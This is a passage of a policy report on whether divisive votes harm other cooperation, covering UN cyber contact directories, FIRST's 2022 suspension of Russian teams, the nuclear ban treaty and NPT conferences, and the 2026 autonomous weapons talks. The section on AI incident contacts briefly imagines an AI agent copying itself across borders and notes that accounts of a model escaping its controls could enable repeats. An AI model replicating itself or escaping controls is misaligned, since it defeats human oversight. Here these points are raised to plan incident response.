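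If such an office later took on a disputed task, such as naming the government behind an AI-enabled attack, its members could fund that task from a separate budget. The OPCW did this in part in 2018, when its Conference approved, by 94 votes to 26, a special fund for the computer systems the new work required. The rest of the money for that work stayed in the main budget, so states that objected to naming attackers also voted against funding inspections. A fully separate budget would have let them oppose the disputed work without opposing inspections, but it might have left that work short of money.

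## Cyber incident contacts after the United Nations split in 2018

In 2018 the UN General Assembly responded to a dispute over cyber security by creating two groups, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Since May 2024 governments from both camps have kept officials on a shared UN list of contacts for cyberattacks. But Russia has lost its place in an older and richer exchange of information among the technical teams that respond to attacks. The teams' association suspended its Russian members in March 2022, a month after the invasion of Ukraine and more than three years after the UN vote.

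### Two resolutions on one subject

Russia first raised the subject in 1998, in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. In *Cyber arms control and resilience*, Tikk traces this to Russian concern about American information warfare doctrines. The Assembly then relied on small groups of government experts, which worked by consensus and first met in 2004. By 2015 they had agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour online and proposed a directory of national contacts. The next group ended in 2017 without an agreed report, largely because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations.

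The two resolutions of 2018 proposed different ways to restart the work. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *United Nations Doubles Its Workload* explains, Russia wanted an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, to study the existing norms, identify new ones and consider a regular UN dialogue. The United States wanted another expert group to study how international law applies and how to make states comply with the existing norms.

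The committee approved the Russian text by 109 votes to 45 and the American text by 139 to 11, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly decides to continue GGE and establish an open-ended group*. The UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018) records that the full Assembly adopted the Russian text on 5 December by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. Western states voted against it, eastern Europe was divided, and most of Latin America, Asia and Africa voted in favour, according to APC, a network of digital rights groups. Some opponents argued that abandoning the expert format and distorting agreed norms "risks destroying hard won international consensus".

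The two camps also continue to disagree about what the talks should produce. Russia wants a binding treaty on what states may do online. Most governments see no need for one and think it would cause confusion, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

The Russian resolution was divisive, but it required very little of the states that opposed it. It created a group for discussion that had to work by consensus, so the 46 opponents could attend without fearing that a majority would impose new norms on them. By contrast, the majority at the chemical weapons inspectorate that same year created a new power that opponents then had to help pay for. Many governments also avoided taking sides at the United Nations. At least 55 must have supported both texts, since the two committee votes total 248 in favour and the UN has 193 members. The Philippines was one of them, and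 it urged the United States and Russia to work together to avoid duplication, according to a UN record of the debate.

### How the two tracks became one

Both groups produced agreed reports in 2021. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), compares their recommendations for reducing misunderstandings between states. The working group gave priority to voluntary exchanges about threats and to exercises between technical teams. The rival groups also both moved towards setting up national contacts. The working group discussed a network of them, and the expert group described in more detail what they would do.

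That expert group was the last, but a second working group, open to all members, continued until July 2025. The United States and its allies therefore ended up working in the format they had voted against. On 11 July 2025 the group agreed by consensus on a final report that created a permanent UN body on cyber security, the Global Mechanism (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). On 1 December the General Assembly endorsed the body without a vote (Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*).

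The Global Mechanism held its first full session in July 2026. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* includes opening remarks by the UN's disarmament chief, who said that cyber security had stood out in her nine years in office as a field where states regularly found consensus, even when relations were bad. She has an interest in praising work that her office supports, but the agreements of 2021 and 2025 are evidence for her claim.

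The old disputes continued inside the new body. In March 2026, Russia, Iran, China and a few others argued that members should approve the leaders of its two thematic groups by consensus. A broad coalition wanted the chair to choose them, and she did, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). In July, Russia again pressed for binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian association NAIIS.

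A dispute over outside experts has done more practical harm. Of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part in 2026, governments blocked 50, and Russia alone objected to 43. Under the procedure, a single objection is enough, and the objecting government need not give a reason. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) notes that many incident responders and security companies therefore missed the July session. They are best placed to tell diplomats what a useful contact list needs. The 2018 vote is a doubtful cause, because Hakmeh and Kaspar attribute such objections to geopolitical disagreement and to competing views on whether governments alone should decide these matters.

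The split may also have delayed the directory, which experts proposed in 2015 and governments could not use until 2024. But progress had already stopped in 2017, before the vote. The vote also created the first UN cyber group in which every member could discuss the idea. Even after states agreed in August 2022 to set up the directory, they took another 21 months to settle the details and collect the names.

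### How the directory works

A government that joins the directory names diplomatic and technical contacts, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps the list. In the Russian design described in PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, the diplomatic contact arranges consultations and handles political questions, while the technical contact shares threat and incident data and provides help.

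Suppose attackers disable a country's hospitals from servers in another country, and the two governments have no working relationship on cyber security. The attacked country's technical team can look up its counterpart and ask it to examine the servers. The counterpart may investigate, ask for more evidence or never reply. Taking part is voluntary, and each government decides what information to share.

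Membership grew quickly at first, then more slowly. The launch figure comes from Dominioni, the February 2025 figure from Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), and the October 2025 figure from UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). The latest figure comes from Russia's statement in July 2026, in the United Nations transcript of the debate.

| Date | States in the directory | Share of UN members |
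|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 92 | 48% |
| February 2025 | 116 | 60% |
| October 2025 | more than 120 | more than 62% |
| July 2026 | 125 | 65% |

The disarmament office tests the list with a "ping", an email that asks every contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It sent the first in June 2024. In March 2025 it ran the first simulation exercise with UNIDIR and the UN's telecommunications agency. The final report of 2025 calls for both kinds of test to continue regularly. A reply to a ping shows that somebody reads the inbox and is willing to answer the UN, but not that they would answer a rival government or could reach an engineer at night.

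### The directory in 2026

Russia, which claims the directory as its own initiative, told the July session that some governments had named organisations with no authority to cooperate on incidents and that others could not keep a technical contact available. It also complained of "dead contacts" and wanted the UN to tell states the results of the pings. Unresponsive contacts resemble the silent members of the document standards committee, except that they leave a gap in the directory without stopping other states from using it.

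Governments have not agreed on a form for requests either. The disarmament office offered a sample in spring 2025, but the working group did not adopt it. In July 2026 Thailand suggested adding fields for urgency and confidentiality, while Russia wanted more precise technical data for the technical contacts.

Small states also have a staffing problem. Vanuatu told the session that the same few officials have to run the UN directory, the contact network under the UN cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and direct links between technical teams. It asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose. Australia warned against overwhelming national contacts with requests or expecting too much of them.

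Russia, at least, has apparently tried to use the directory for real requests, since it complained that some governments ignore its requests for political reasons. It said this was particularly true of countries that accuse others of cyberattacks without evidence. But no government seems to have publicly described an incident that the directory helped to resolve. Digital Watch reports "highly mixed feedback" from states on its use. Argentina told the session that the directory's success would depend on regular tests and on states gaining the confidence to use it when they needed it.

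Governments also disagree about what contact is for. The Russian Federation's *Russia statement on CBMs OEWG intersessionals* (2022) proposed professional cooperation between experts in place of "groundless attribution of computer attacks", and at a session in July 2026 Russia described the directory as an alternative to public accusations. Tonga described a very different kind of successful cooperation at the same session. After an attack on its health system in 2025, partners it already knew sent help quickly, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those they held responsible. A government that wants to keep the option of accusing Russia may suspect that a Russian request for technical evidence is an attempt to find out what it knows. It might then ignore the request even if its contact is on duty and well trained.

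### The break among the response teams

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an association of the technical teams that governments, companies and universities rely on during a cyberattack. Its members can warn one another about an attack in progress, describe the traces it leaves so that others can detect it, and discuss flaws that need fixing. Much of this information is useless if it arrives a week late, and some of it would help attackers if it leaked, so sharing it depends on teams knowing and trusting each other before an attack.

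In March 2022 FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. CovertAction Magazine, an outlet strongly hostile to American policy, names the Bank of Russia's response centre and the national team RU-CERT among those suspended. The Russian security company Kaspersky also received a letter. In reply, Kaspersky ICS CERT (2022) called the suspension temporary and objected that it damaged the trust on which the whole profession relies.

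FIRST may have made the decision because it is an American non-profit organisation and has to obey American sanctions and export controls, which the government tightened sharply after the invasion. Its members may also have been unwilling to send sensitive warnings to teams that answer to the Russian state. Both possible reasons stem from the war. The Russian teams were still members three years after the General Assembly vote, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused the decision.

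The suspension shut the Russian teams out of FIRST's channels and meetings. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings this stopped. Some contact probably continued, since engineers who know each other can still write privately and security companies publish part of their research. But a private message reaches one team instead of the hundreds that a warning through FIRST can reach. Teams outside Russia are affected too, because a Russian team that discovers a flaw in widely used software now has fewer ways to tell the people who could fix it. FIRST does not seem to have announced that the suspended members have returned.

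A direct exchange between the American and Russian governments ended at about the same time. PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* describes a "short-lived Russia-US cyber détente" that lasted from a June 2021 summit until February 2022. These consultations began two and a half years after the two governments opposed each other in the General Assembly, so the vote had not ruled out closer cooperation. But they were the governments' third attempt in about a decade, which suggests that such contact was already fragile before the war.

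After the 2021 summit, President Putin said that Russia had answered every American inquiry about cyber incidents, while the United States had ignored all of Russia's. Russia made much the same complaint about other governments in 2026. Neither statement is independent evidence, but they make it harder to attribute unanswered requests to the war alone.

### Why the directory lasted

A split over governance seems to have allowed practical contact, while war and sanctions cut it off. But governments also built the directory during the war, which complicates this contrast. Russia was attending a meeting of the UN working group in the last week of March 2022, when Kaspersky published its reply to FIRST. The Russian delegate rejected accusations of cyberattacks as "completely unfounded" and accused the United States of attacking Russia (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). That August the group agreed by consensus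 to set up the directory.

The war therefore cannot fully explain the different outcomes. FIRST's rules also allowed it to suspend a member, whereas the UN working group needed Russia's consent for every decision and could not have excluded Russia from a list open to all UN members. Russia also had a stake in the directory's success, and paid for a UNIDIR event in October 2025 on how to improve the directory. Russia might have been much less willing to support the directory if it had been an American idea.

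But the directory may have survived mainly because governments have to do so little to take part. They can join by submitting a few names and then share nothing. Dominioni's account of the talks supports this explanation. Proposals for openness about states' cyber capabilities, compulsory forms for requests, and a council to decide who was behind an attack failed to win wide support. Some states also had concerns about adding a platform for sharing information in real time. Delegations accepted exercises and tests more readily once these were presented as ways to make the directory work rather than as separate commitments.

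If states could agree only on a directory this limited, its survival is weak evidence about whether the 2018 split did any harm. Distrust between the two camps might have stopped a fuller exchange from ever starting, so there would have been no breakdown to observe. Governments' positions give some reason to doubt this. The United States and China both hesitated over the directory at first, and both were wary of giving private organisations formal roles. China and the Netherlands both supported making the disclosure of software flaws a global measure, and that proposal failed too. The reluctance did not divide states the way the 2018 vote had, which suggests that ordinary concerns about sovereignty and secrecy mattered more.

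Even a thin directory has some value. The Netherlands pointed out in July 2026 that it is most useful where governments previously had no clear line of contact. Close allies can usually find each other's engineers without it, but for two governments that rarely speak, a working address could prevent hours of delay if the recipient chooses to answer. The directory is therefore good evidence that states can agree on a channel after a divisive vote, but weak evidence that they will send useful information through it.

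### Contacts for AI incidents

Governments could probably agree on a similar directory for AI incidents even after a bitter vote on frontier models. An outvoted government might join it and then stop answering, and the membership count would not reflect this. The same weakness could affect a direct line between two countries, such as the one the United States and China agreed on for AI incidents in September 2026.

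A better test than a ping would be for governments to send practice requests to each other, including to rivals, and measure how many get a useful technical answer within a day. Governments may resist publishing the results by country, but they could accept a private report to each state on its own contacts and a public figure for the whole list. The public figure would still show whether answers fell after a vote.

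They could also agree in advance on a short form for urgent warnings. It might cover what kind of system has failed, whether the failure is continuing, which other systems could be affected and what the recipient should switch off. The cyber directory opened in 2024 and still had no agreed form two years later. If an AI agent were copying itself across borders, two teams might not have time to work out what to ask each other.

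A fuller exchange among AI developers and testing institutes would face the same problem as FIRST. An association has to register in some country, and that country's sanctions may force it to exclude some members. The host country could exempt urgent safety warnings before a crisis begins, when it is easier to argue that the warnings benefit every country. The exemption would have to be narrow, because a full account of how a model escaped its controls could also help someone repeat the escape. It would also work only if engineers on both sides were still willing to write to each other.

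## The nuclear ban treaty and the feared damage to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A year before the United Nations split over cyber security, many of the same governments split over the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty's opponents publicly predicted what other cooperation it would damage, so their prediction can be checked against later events.

The UN General Assembly authorised talks on a ban in December 2016. On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, as Sanders-Zakre reported in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (2017). The treaty's members may not develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory.

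Support for the treaty looks almost unanimous in the vote count because most of its opponents stayed away. All nine states known or believed to have nuclear weapons boycotted the talks and the vote: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Many of their allies did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, called for a vote instead of adoption by consensus and then cast the only vote against the treaty. Dutch delegates argued that the treaty conflicted with their NATO obligations, contained provisions that nobody could verify, and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

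### What the opponents predicted

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most of the 191 members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five members that have them promise to pursue disarmament, and all members get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check whether the members without nuclear weapons keep their promise.

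In September 2017 NATO warned that the ban risked undermining the NPT and the safeguards, and would create "divisions and divergences" when governments needed to stand together against North Korea's nuclear programme. The five nuclear powers in the NPT raised similar concerns in October 2018. In their *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government, they said the ban was already dividing disarmament bodies and could make further progress harder.

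Not all of this damage would count as spillover. Both treaties deal with disarmament, so a worse quarrel about disarmament would still be part of the original dispute. Weaker inspections, less cooperation on nuclear safety or a break in ordinary defence ties would be spillover, because they would harm separate work.

The most specific threat to other cooperation came from the ban treaty's opponents. Sweden had voted for the treaty. That summer the American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, reportedly wrote to his Swedish counterpart that signing it could endanger cooperation between the two countries' defence industries and would prevent Sweden from joining NATO. Defense News' *Mattis reportedly threatens Swedish defense cooperation over nuclear treaty* (2017) relied on a Swedish newspaper for the letter's contents. The Pentagon would not discuss the letter, but a spokesman said the treaty could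 affect American cooperation with its members "on issues of mutual interest". NATO's secretary-general also suggested that the alliance's cooperation with Sweden could weaken, according to the Daily Herald.

Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official, doubted that Washington would downgrade its relations with a close friend over a treaty, since this could damage American security too. Space War's *Sweden says not signing UN nuclear treaty* reported that Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign and to seek observer status instead. The American threat may have worked, but Sweden also had its own doubts about which weapons the treaty covered and how it related to the NPT, and its defence minister had reportedly opposed signing in 2017. If the threat did work, researchers would find no break in cooperation because Sweden did not sign.

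### What Dutch researchers found in the first months

Within months of the vote, Van der Putten and colleagues at the Clingendael Institute in The Hague studied whether tension over nuclear arms control had harmed cooperation on territorial integrity, meaning respect for existing borders. They expected harm there if anywhere, because people often see both fields as cornerstones of international cooperation. They also asked whether growing cooperation against terrorism had helped the fight against organised crime.

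Nine of the 14 interviews covered the ban treaty, and four of those also covered terrorism. The other five covered only terrorism. The interviewees were mostly officials and researchers from the Netherlands, Russia and the United States, and they were generally firm that the nuclear quarrel had not spread. Some attributed this to the specialisation of diplomats, the modest priority of the subject and the age of the quarrel. They said that countries without nuclear weapons had complained about slow disarmament for decades, and that the ban had only made the complaint more visible.

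They described a much stronger effect in the other direction. Several said the confrontation over Crimea and eastern Ukraine affected almost everything else between Russia and the United States. Two recalled that President Putin sent his foreign minister to the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, while most other countries sent a head of state or government.

The terrorism case partly supports the view that disputes over politically prominent subjects spread further than disputes over technical ones. Cooperation between Russia and the West against both terrorism and organised crime depended on the general state of relations. European Union governments, which trusted each other's courts, did extend their cooperation on terrorism to ordinary crime. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, they agreed to share airline passenger records, which can also help police catch ordinary criminals.

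But the Crimea and ban treaty cases differ in what was done as well as in the field involved. Russia took territory by force, whereas the ban treaty changed no nuclear power's obligations, as NATO stressed. That difference may have mattered more than the field. Nuclear weapons are at least as central to the security of the states that rely on them as most borders are, so a decision that took some of those weapons away might have damaged cooperation as widely as the annexation did.

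The study is also a weak test of the opponents' prediction, because it relied on interviewees' recollections and looked for damage to cooperation on borders, not to the NPT itself. The ministries that commissioned it belonged to the one government that had voted no, but that government had predicted harm, so its influence is unlikely to explain why the study found so little harm. Van der Putten and colleagues thought the ban was so far working as a layer on top of the NPT, but that this could change if frustration grew.

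### The review conferences of 2022 and 2026

Members of the NPT usually meet every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Supporters and opponents of the ban both attend, so any damage to the NPT would probably show at these meetings.

| Review conference | Final document | Main obstacle | The ban treaty's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | agreed | none | did not yet exist |
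| 2015 | none | a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction | did not yet exist |
| 2022 | none | the Russian-occupied nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine | short mention in the final draft |
| 2026 | none | Iran's nuclear programme | mention in the final draft |

In August 2022 Russia alone rejected the final draft. Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, report that Russia demanded changes to several paragraphs, including one on the importance of Ukrainian control over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russian forces had seized the plant that March.

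Disagreements about the ban treaty never threatened to derail the conference, according to Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, although some had feared that the treaty would be a flashpoint. Its members had made it known well beforehand that they would not make it central to the debate. They proposed wording that presented it and the NPT as complementary, then settled for a short factual mention. According to The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022), France and some other countries opposed even that, but did not break consensus over it. Both sides therefore gave way on the ban treaty to protect an agreement they wanted more.

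The 2026 conference opened two months after the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran for the second time in less than a year. American delegates insisted on language faulting Iran, and the final draft contained a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which Iran would not accept. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that Iran also objected because the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

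That draft still referred to the ban treaty. The American delegate nevertheless said that his government had been prepared to accept the draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In 2020 the United States had written to countries that had ratified the ban, urging them to withdraw. The delegate's statement is not conclusive, because no one had to take a formal position on the text. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) also notes that delegations try to avoid blame on the last day. Still, nothing in these accounts suggests that the ban treaty caused the conference to fail.

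The record of NPT review conferences is too short to show that the ban made agreement less likely. Both conferences since 2017 have failed, but so had four of the nine before them, in 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015, according to Arms Control Today's *10th NPT Review Conference*. If each conference had a four-in-nine chance of failing, two in a row would fail about 20% of the time.

The final obstacles in both years arose from wars, which supports the interviewees' view that disputes over central security interests spread widely. Disagreement over the paragraphs on Ukraine and Iran prevented agreement on everything else in the documents, including nuclear energy and risk reduction. The 2022 disputes, however, were closely related to the NPT's own subject matter, since the treaty covers peaceful nuclear facilities, so they were not purely external.

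An older disagreement, over disarmament, also weakened the drafts. Flatoff and Kimball report that in 2026 the five nuclear powers, despite their differences, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both their resistance and the Iran war. Similar resistance had helped produce the ban treaty, which Muller and Wunderlich (2020) describe as the product of more than fifty years of dispute about disarmament. SIPRI's *Opposing trends* (2018) called the lack of progress on disarmament the NPT's most urgent problem. Slow disarmament therefore contributed to both the ban treaty and the strain on the NPT, and it would have strained the NPT even without a ban.

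### Inspections, and what remains of the prediction

The opponents' case is strongest on safeguards. The 2017 ban treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to have at least a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard arrangement under the NPT. It does not require the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, making them more likely to find a hidden programme. Sweden and Switzerland wanted the treaty to refer to the protocol. Brazil opposed making a voluntary commitment compulsory, and the conference president left the reference out, as Sanders-Zakre reports.

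The five nuclear powers complained that the ban fell short of the highest non-proliferation standards, and two countries that voted for it had also wanted stronger ones. A world without nuclear weapons would need very thorough inspections, because even a small secret arsenal would give its owner a great advantage. A government that resists the protocol can now also cite a recent disarmament treaty that does not require it.

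But the NPT does not require the protocol either, so the ban treaty did not lower the existing minimum. The ban treaty also requires its members to keep the agreements they already have with the IAEA, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Submission to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs*. A country that had accepted the stricter inspections could hardly use the ban treaty as a reason to drop them.

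Legal duties do not show how much access inspectors receive. A proper test would compare the ban's members with similar countries outside it, before and after it took effect in January 2021. It would cover whether they had adopted the protocol and how readily they answered inspectors' questions. Iran, the subject of the most prominent safeguards dispute of these years, voted for the ban in 2017. However, Britain told the 2026 conference that Iran had failed to cooperate fully for more than two decades, which would mean the problem began long before the vote.

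The nuclear powers do not seem to have punished the IAEA for the ban. In their 2018 statement condemning the treaty, they pledged full support for the agency. They also kept up some contact with each other, and officials from all five met in Riyadh in February 2024 with Russia in the chair, two years into its full-scale war in Ukraine (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Such meetings show that some specialist contact can survive a dispute over territory, but they are not evidence of how the five got on with the ban's supporters, because all five opposed it.

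Gradual damage is harder to rule out. Canadian Pugwash Group's *Folding the Umbrella* argued that the boycott of the talks had created a "schism" among NPT members that would be hard to repair. The ban treaty also gives dissatisfied governments another place to pursue disarmament, and they might come to care less about whether the NPT succeeds. In 2026 Elbahtimy noticed widespread indifference to the final draft among the NPT's traditional supporters. He argues that failed conferences matter even if technical work continues, because a treaty's authority depends on its members' willingness to invest in it.

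However, Elbahtimy links that indifference to how weak the draft had become and does not blame the ban. The ban's supporters also compromised in 2022, which they would have been less willing to do if they had lost interest in the NPT. Gradual damage remains possible, but there is little evidence of it so far.

An AI treaty might not be as harmless as the nuclear ban. The ban binds only states that join it, and both its supporters and its opponents wanted to preserve the older NPT. If most countries adopted a limit on frontier models and the United States and China stayed out, joint testing might continue much as before, although the limit would not bind the leading developers. If the majority tried to enforce the limit by keeping American or Chinese models out of their markets, the American and Chinese governments would have much more reason to retaliate. They would also have less to lose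 than the nuclear powers did, because cooperation on AI safety has no equivalent of the NPT.

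## The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

Opponents of the nuclear ban treaty could boycott the talks, but they could not stop other states from adopting it by vote. Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly worked in a forum where a single opponent can block them. In November 2026 they needed all 128 parties to an older weapons convention to consent. Russia withheld its consent, first over the agenda and then over the word "negotiate". The parties did agree to work on autonomous weapons for two more years, but they did not review their existing rules on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms.

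An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Government experts have discussed such weapons since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. According to Anews, they cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. One protocol deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

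The parties decide everything by consensus, including procedure. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), many other international bodies can settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but this convention cannot. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus at the convention has gradually changed from an aspiration into a requirement for any action.

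### The proposals and the mandate

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had asked it to launch treaty negotiations with a one-year deadline. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports the terms of the main proposals.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
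|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | a new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Alternative in the conference papers | a new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | a non-binding document | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | an instrument of undecided legal status | report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Russia's foreign ministry called restrictions or bans premature, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules. The European Union wanted an ambitious mandate but left the legal form open, and France looked for a compromise with binding and non-binding parts.

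China's position was less clear. It had abstained in October on a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and a French researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* described its "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In Geneva, however, China and Iran were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

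The adopted mandate requires the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, which only allowed them to formulate elements of an instrument.

### How the quarrel over observers unfolded

The dispute began before the conference, when the parties to the protocol on explosive remnants of war held their annual meeting on Thursday 12 November and the parties to the protocol on mines and booby traps held theirs the next day. Løvold reports that Russia would accept an agenda and rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted when observers could speak. Observers would get a single slot at the end of the day and have to speak "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. Both meetings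 closed without adopting an agenda.

The restriction would have applied to every observer organisation, including campaign groups and the Red Cross, but Russia's complaint was about the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland said the Russian conditions would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Germany said they would undermine the conference president's powers, and the United States and Panama also objected.

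On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda as well. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) described this as a dispute over observer rights. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, halted the formal proceedings before noon and began private consultations, which continued on Tuesday. Diplomats cited in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) said Russian objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. The parties held a few public sessions but did much of their work in private, informal talks.

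On Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. By that evening the main parts of the proposed mandate were in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed on.

On Friday the parties considered negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty then gave up one phrase after another during the night. At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. delegates had removed both because of Russia's objections.

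The move to private talks shut out states that are not parties to the convention, as well as the observers whose speaking rights the quarrel had begun over. Egypt has signed the convention but is not a party to it. On the last day, its delegation shouted at the president in protest, Antena 3 reports.

### What work the parties lost

A year before the conference, the parties recommended an agenda, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces. The agenda included a review of how the convention and all its protocols were working, and proposals to change the existing protocols. The final document of the 2026 conference, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, shows how much of this failed. It does not name the states responsible or give their reasons.

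| Planned work | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Annual conference on explosive remnants of war | ended without an agenda |
| Annual conference on mines and booby traps | ended without an agenda |
| Review of the convention and its protocols | did not take place |
| Final declaration | adopted without its opening part |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons | two more years of work |
| Dates, costs and staff for later work | approved |

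Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, was disappointed that procedural disagreements had kept the parties from reviewing how states carry out the convention at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties, Anews reported. At a review, governments can question each other's use of mines or incendiary weapons and discuss better ways to clear unexploded munitions. The convention's rules still applied without the review. Experts on the two protocols were due to meet earlier in November, so they may have exchanged some technical information. But the next review conference is not due until 2031, and the annual meeting in November 2027 will last only three days.

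### Whether autonomous weapons were the cause

Russia's refusal to accept negotiations cannot have caused most of this loss, because it came on the last night, after both protocol meetings had failed and the formal review had run out of time. Russia may have delayed the conference because it expected a fight over the mandate. The consensus rule already let it refuse any mandate it disliked, but delay could still have helped Russia by leaving the other delegations fewer hours to pressure it.

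The two disputes also divided states differently. The United States shared Russia's dislike of a binding treaty but objected to Russia's conditions on observers. In September, Russia did not block the expert group on autonomous weapons from adopting its report by consensus, but it then held up the meetings on mines and unexploded munitions. That would be odd if autonomous weapons had been its main reason for stopping meetings.

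The war in Ukraine explains these facts better. Russia cited the EU's statements about the war, a reason that applied equally to all three November meetings. Earlier review conferences also fit this explanation. In 2016 the parties adopted an agenda and rules of procedure, according to the United Nations, and also set up the expert group on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* shows that in December 2021, two months before the full-scale invasion, one of the main committees drafted a report and the parties had a draft final declaration to work on. States already disagreed about autonomous weapons then, but the disagreement did not stop the other work.

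The parties had also been losing meeting time before November 2026. Their 2025 annual meeting was due to last three days, but that September three regional groups said they could not find anyone to chair it. Uganda eventually agreed, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and deal only with administrative decisions. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Varella was not surprised that delegations were reluctant to preside, because at past meetings some states had refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers or insisted on informal sessions. Russia used the same methods in 2026, but Varella does not name the states involved earlier, so her account is better evidence that the problem was old than that Russia had always caused it.

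The dispute over autonomous weapons probably did some of the damage. The parties adopted the new mandate without agreeing on an agenda, so they could still make some decisions without one. They spent the remaining hours arguing about a few words on autonomous weapons, and nobody seems to have kept delegates up until 4:00 to save the discussion of mines. If the mandate had been easier to agree on, they might have had time for at least an informal review.

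The war and the weapons dispute are also hard to separate completely. Campaigners suggested to The Straits Times that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. If they are right, both the war and the weapons dispute gave Russia a reason to silence observers. Still, the war is more likely the main cause, so the lost review is at most partly spillover from the argument over a treaty.

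### The October vote in New York

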